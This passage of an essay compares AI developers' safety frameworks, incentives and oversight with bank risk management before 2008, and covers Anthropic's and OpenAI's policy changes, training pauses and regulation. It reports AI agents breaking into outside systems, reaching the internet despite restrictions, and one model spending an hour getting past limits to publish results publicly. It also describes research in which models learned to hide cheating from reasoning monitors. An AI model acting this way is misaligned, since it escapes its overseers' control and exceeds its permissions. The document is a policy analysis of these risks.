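The bank pattern fits AI developers better when the developer and its founders survive the disaster. Amodei's example was a botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The owners of the damaged computers would bear most of that cost, and the developer might pay only what they could prove in court that it owed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a model adds $7 billion to a developer's value but has a 5% chance of leading to a cyberattack that costs $300 billion. The developer would pay $60 billion of this and outsiders would bear the rest. On average, its shareholders gain $4 billion ($7 billion − 5% × $60 billion), and a founder with 1.4% of the company gains $56 million. Outsiders lose an average of $12 billion (5% × $240 billion). The founder could judge the risk correctly and still think the release worthwhile, just as the manager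 in the earlier example of a hidden tail risk could profit from a trade that was bad for the bank. There is also a 95% chance that the attack would not happen, in which case the release would look like good judgment.

The remedies that economists proposed for banks could also work for AI developers. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, its shareholders would lose $8 billion on average and would want the release delayed. Companies could also hold back part of their executives' pay for several years and cancel it after a serious incident. Neither remedy would deter anyone from risking human extinction, because no one would be left to enforce the penalties. They might still reduce that risk indirectly, because a developer that had to pay for small failures to control its models would have a reason to learn from them before the models became more powerful.

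### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's position in its filing is similar to Charles Prince's at Citigroup. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for others, but will take the other steps to slow AI only if the whole industry does.

The filing also fits poorly with Amodei's warnings. In September he wanted to slow down partly because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. Six weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that this process was its core plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Investors received a calmer account than readers of Amodei's essays, although someone who believes both documents could argue that Anthropic must race until everyone agrees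 to stop.

Financial pressure alone does not force Anthropic to race. Zinner found that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and Mowshowitz put the cash it already had at $131 billion. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the same rate, even without any revenue. A long slowdown would be harder, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Like JPMorgan when it stayed out of most mortgage CDOs, Anthropic could afford to fall behind for a while. Its leaders may be more afraid of losing customers, researchers and influence than of running out of money.

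Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which complicates any agreement to slow AI development. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement between competitors.

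Leaders can publicly support the same proposal without having made a deal, so their support is weak evidence of one. But the subscribers have identified a real difficulty, because an agreement to build AI more slowly could protect the public, protect the companies from competition, or do both. Altman's answer is sound for work that a company can do alone, such as testing its own models, but it doesn't help a company that would slow down only if it were sure its rivals were doing the same.

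Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. If a government set the pace, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and the leading company could not write the terms to suit itself. Prince also wanted rules for every bank, but the bankers' association resisted the mortgage guidance regulators proposed in 2005. AI companies' response to detailed rules that cost them money will therefore be better evidence of their intentions than their support for a slowdown in principle.

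American rules would not bind developers in China. Amodei argues that if careful companies don't build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. The risk of slowing down depends on how far ahead American developers are, and their lead helps safety only if they are willing to use some of it. With a six-month lead, they could all take three extra months for safety work and still be ahead, but a two-year pause would need China's agreement.

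The argument about China also depends on which danger people have in mind. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the fear is that a government will use it to dominate others. But a careless American developer is as dangerous as a careless Chinese one if the fear is that nobody will be able to control AI.

### Would abstaining leave AI to less careful developers?

A banker who refused to make a reckless loan protected his own bank, whatever his competitors did. An AI developer cannot protect itself by refusing to build a dangerous system, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would kill its staff too. If the developer is also more careful than its rivals, leaving the field could make everyone less safe. Prince did not claim that Citigroup's lending made the financial system safer. The developers' argument for continuing is therefore better than the bankers' was, if its assumptions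 are true.

One assumption is that rivals would behave the same way if the careful company left. In the earlier example of four equally matched companies, the total risk rose from 20% to 25% when the one careful company dropped out. But if the rivals had been hurrying to keep up with it, they might take more time after it left. If that cut their risk from 25% to 18%, the world would be safer without the careful company. Staying makes the world safer only if the rivals' risk would be above 20% after the company left. Nobody can observe what that risk would be, and the people estimating it own shares in the company.

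Bankers' excuses about competition were easier to check, because some banks cut back on buyout loans and suffered no serious harm. No one can observe how AI would have developed over the past few years without Anthropic.

The argument has also added competitors. In a 2015 e-mail later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman suggested to Musk that if AI was going to be built anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in January 2021, and Musk, who had also left, started xAI in 2023. Each new company may have been more careful than the ones its founders distrusted, but it also gave the others another reason to hurry.

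A developer could use the same reasoning to justify almost anything. It can release a model early because a rival is about to do so, then train a larger one because the rival has caught up. At every stage the company can say that stopping would leave the field to somebody worse, so the argument sets no stopping point. A developer that relies on it can continue even when it thinks its own product is dangerous, whereas bankers who kept buying super senior tranches had to believe that the tranches were safe.

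In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A company that was racing only to keep AI out of careless hands should be glad to make such a promise. By September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing. OpenAI may sincerely believe that Anthropic is too careless or that artificial general intelligence is still too far away, but the charter left both judgments to OpenAI.

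## Limits, tests and safety staff at AI developers

OpenAI's charter left OpenAI to decide when its own promise applied. Developers have since tried to make their promises more definite by publishing safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have ready before it trains or releases such a model. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

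An AI developer's safety framework works much like a bank's risk limit. The company sets it, checks its own compliance and can change it, as Lehman's executives changed their limit when it restricted them.

### How the limits have moved

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risk. For a model with a Critical capability, it must do so during development.

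Four revisions since 2025 have given the two companies more freedom:

| Date | Developer | Old rule | New rule | How near the limit was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements did not depend on competitors | OpenAI may relax them if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Three months later OpenAI treated a model as High in biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security covers sophisticated insiders who might steal a model | It does not | Anthropic had to meet ASL-3 eight days later |
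| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No promise to pause | Anthropic doubted that it could meet the next requirements alone |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Make a formal argument for safety once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommend such an argument to the whole industry, at a higher threshold | Two weeks earlier Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that AI had reached the old threshold |

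Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change as a minor revision. The company then put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the policy did force it to add some real protections. But the company had narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

The change to the research threshold is harder to dismiss as minor. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that threshold. The next threshold is AI that can achieve two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

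Anthropic had reasons besides convenience. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but had found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also thought that some of the security it would eventually need was impossible without government help.

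Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Strict limits can make the people who measure risk want a low reading, and UBS's staff were in a similar position when they judged harsher stress scenarios unrealistic.

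Competition also played a part. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Charles Prince gave a similar defence of Citigroup's lending, but after the losses. Anthropic's policy had always contained an exception for competition. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

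Few readers seem to have understood the promise as conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of that piece recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to them as depending on other companies. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

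Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was probably not a sudden response to Claude Opus 4.6, although the timing looks bad. Anthropic also announced what it was doing, whereas Lehman's executives backdated an increase in their risk limit and took the limit off the board's chart. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a promise to pause that Anthropic would not keep, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also pointed out that the public had lost a warning, because a pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Anthropic can now publish a report calling the risk unacceptable, release the model anyway, and attract much less attention.

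### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work. On 7 August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company determined that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. The company halted one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which before July had covered only the work it considered riskiest. The extra monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

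No Lehman executive gave up anything comparable because of a risk limit. But the threshold was not OpenAI's only reason, since the company had suffered a serious and embarrassing break-in a month earlier. OpenAI also continued some Astra training under tighter security, and decided for itself whether this made the risk small enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

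Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. A month later, Dario Amodei disclosed similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

The second pause shows how OpenAI's new controls worked in practice. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through the internet, although OpenAI thought it had cut off the agent's access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In August the company had announced that staff should pause any activity suspected of breaching a critical security boundary unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule applied here, staff acted about two hours late.

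OpenAI admitted that its argument for the safety of this training had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so, and this assumption was correct. After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided on the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

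In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's revised controls. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and software automatically stops the training if a model reaches the internet anyway. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. The automatic stop should prevent another delay like the one in September, which lasted two and a half hours. The central system would not have helped then, because the time was spent deciding to give the order.

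The company trains models to behave as intended, restricts what they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. Suppose each of these four protections fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one attempt in 100 involves a model capable enough to defeat all four at once, the combined failure rate is slightly over 1 in 100, about a hundred times higher. Analysts of CDOs made a similar mistake to assuming independence here when they treated BBB tranches as unlikely to fail together.

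OpenAI seems aware of the problem. After the September incident, it added blocking controls in two independent layers, and it has groups of its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. But it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models are built like the ones they defend against, they may share the same weaknesses.

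### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a dangerous task under specified conditions. Like value at risk, it can be an accurate measure and still miss the main danger. For example, a developer can correctly measure a model's ability at one task but learn little about what the model will do over a week of unsupervised work.

OpenAI found such a gap when its staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was told to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. The tests OpenAI ran before giving staff the model had not caught this behaviour. The company withdrew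 the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

The new tests are an improvement, but they cover failures that have already happened. A bank that adds the latest crash to its data will be better prepared for a repeat than for a different crash.

Even a good test cannot easily rule out a rare failure. A model that misbehaves in 3 of every 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure (0.9997^10,000). If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 300 times. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt.

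Banks had better data for estimating their risks than AI developers have. Their analysts had decades of figures on loans and house prices. These included no nationwide fall in prices, but Gerardi and colleagues showed that analysts could still have estimated how many homeowners would default if one happened. Developers might split the chance of an AI catastrophe into the chance that a model attempts something disastrous and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Capability evaluations give some evidence about the chance of success, but nobody has a record from which to estimate how often future models, with different abilities and training, will make such attempts.

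Failing a test does not prove that a model is harmless outside it, because a model too weak for the hardest test could still be strong enough to break into a real company with weaker defences. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model, not Astra, which OpenAI later thought might be Critical.

The tests did give OpenAI some warning, whereas UBS's value-at-risk figures gave none about super senior tranches. Early evidence that Astra might be Critical led OpenAI to tighten security while it was still developing the model.

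### When the measurement changes the model

Training can change how an AI model appears to the people monitoring it, whereas a mortgage does not change when an analyst studies it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but learned to keep its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

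Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning itself. A developer could do so by accident, such as by repeatedly adjusting a model until the monitoring software stopped raising alarms.

OpenAI still relies partly on written reasoning to monitor its models. Fortune (2026) noted that research at Anthropic and elsewhere had found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The company now tests how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release. This is a sensible precaution. At UBS, nobody regularly checked whether the risk reports could still detect the bank's main risk.

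### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can object to a release but cannot block one by itself, which puts it in much the same position as Madelyn Antoncic was in at Lehman.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike, who went to Anthropic, had a dispute with OpenAI, but his complaint was about computing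 power that the company had publicly promised.

Since then OpenAI has given its staff more power to interrupt training. Under a rule it announced in August 2026, employees who receive an alarm must pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. At UBS, by contrast, traders demanded quick approval and risk controllers had to find a reason to refuse. Any OpenAI employee can now propose that the company publish an account of an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

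A release is a harder test of safety staff's authority, because revenue depends on it. In late September, the newsletter A Moveable Feed wrote in *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) that OpenAI had reportedly scrapped the release of its newest model after its researchers raised safety concerns. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also covered the decision. This is encouraging evidence that executives will listen to safety staff, but Richard Fuld also listened to Roger Nagioff after removing Michael Gelband, partly because Gelband was cautious.

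In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, and the public can't tell without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, colleagues may now be slower to talk to outside evaluators.

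In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A founder has the standing to challenge other executives, which HBOS's risk managers lacked. But Kaplan's wealth depends on the company's success, and as chief science officer he helps build the models the policy is supposed to limit. An executive at Lehman had a similar conflict, with a job title that covered both risk and the investments the firm wanted to expand.

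Anthropic's staff can report possible violations anonymously, and many can read its unredacted risk reports. The company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger other developers already pose. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review by outside experts and has had to approve the reviewers. These rules give people other than the chief executive a way to find out about problems, which Lehman's directors did not have.

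### Supervision from outside

The European Commission can now check AI developers without their consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The SEC had far less power over Lehman, which had joined the SEC's programme voluntarily.

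The fines alone may not deter a large developer. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $390 million. In the earlier invented example, releasing one model added $7 billion to a developer's value. Losing access to European customers would cost much more than the fine, but the Commission would have to be willing to take a popular product away from those customers. By comparison, the SEC let Lehman continue even though it knew the bank was over its limit.

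It is also unclear whether the Commission's powers cover internal testing, the most dangerous stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly running on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. The question may be answered soon, as Reuters carried a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

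Developers can also invite outside scrutiny. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the Hugging Face break-in, so the public does not depend entirely on OpenAI's account. But outside testers make mistakes too. Meta disclosed in August that one of its unfinished models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

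A developer could make an outsider's job easier by writing down why it believes a training run is safe. Aviation and nuclear engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended in September that companies should need safety cases to continue frontier training, but acknowledged that these could not yet be as rigorous as in those industries. Even an imperfect safety case has some value. OpenAI could say exactly which of its assumptions had failed on 20 September because it had written them down.

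### Proposals borrowed from banking

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI developers copy a system many banks use. The people who build and sell a product are the first line and must manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report to the board. Schuett argued that this would help companies notice risks that nobody was responsible for, and would give directors information that had not come through management.

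Banks had used the three lines system before 2008, with poor results. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated HBOS, concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the system had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and the risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people bringing in the money. This is consistent with the statistical evidence that creating a risk officer's post does little unless the officer has authority. The system might still help an AI developer if the auditors could read its internal messages, understood its models well enough to question them, and could take their findings to the board without the chief executive's permission.

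Schuett's proposal deals with one company at a time. In July 2026 a paper on macro-prudential AI governance borrowed a different idea from banking. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was safe. Macro-prudential supervisors also check whether the whole system is safe, because banks that look safe individually may all rely on the same assumption. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and a supervisor considers 1% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster is 4.9% a year, which the supervisor might not have accepted. The developers might also share a weakness, such as relying on written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and a supervisor who inspected them separately could miss how much depended on it.

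After 2008, international regulators agreed on a rule that lets national authorities make banks hold extra capital during a boom, when risks build up and people feel safe. An AI supervisor could require longer testing when models are improving quickly. This requirement would apply to every developer, which would answer Anthropic's objection that it cannot keep strict limits alone. But the supervisor would need authority over the leading American companies. In September Donald Trump, who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
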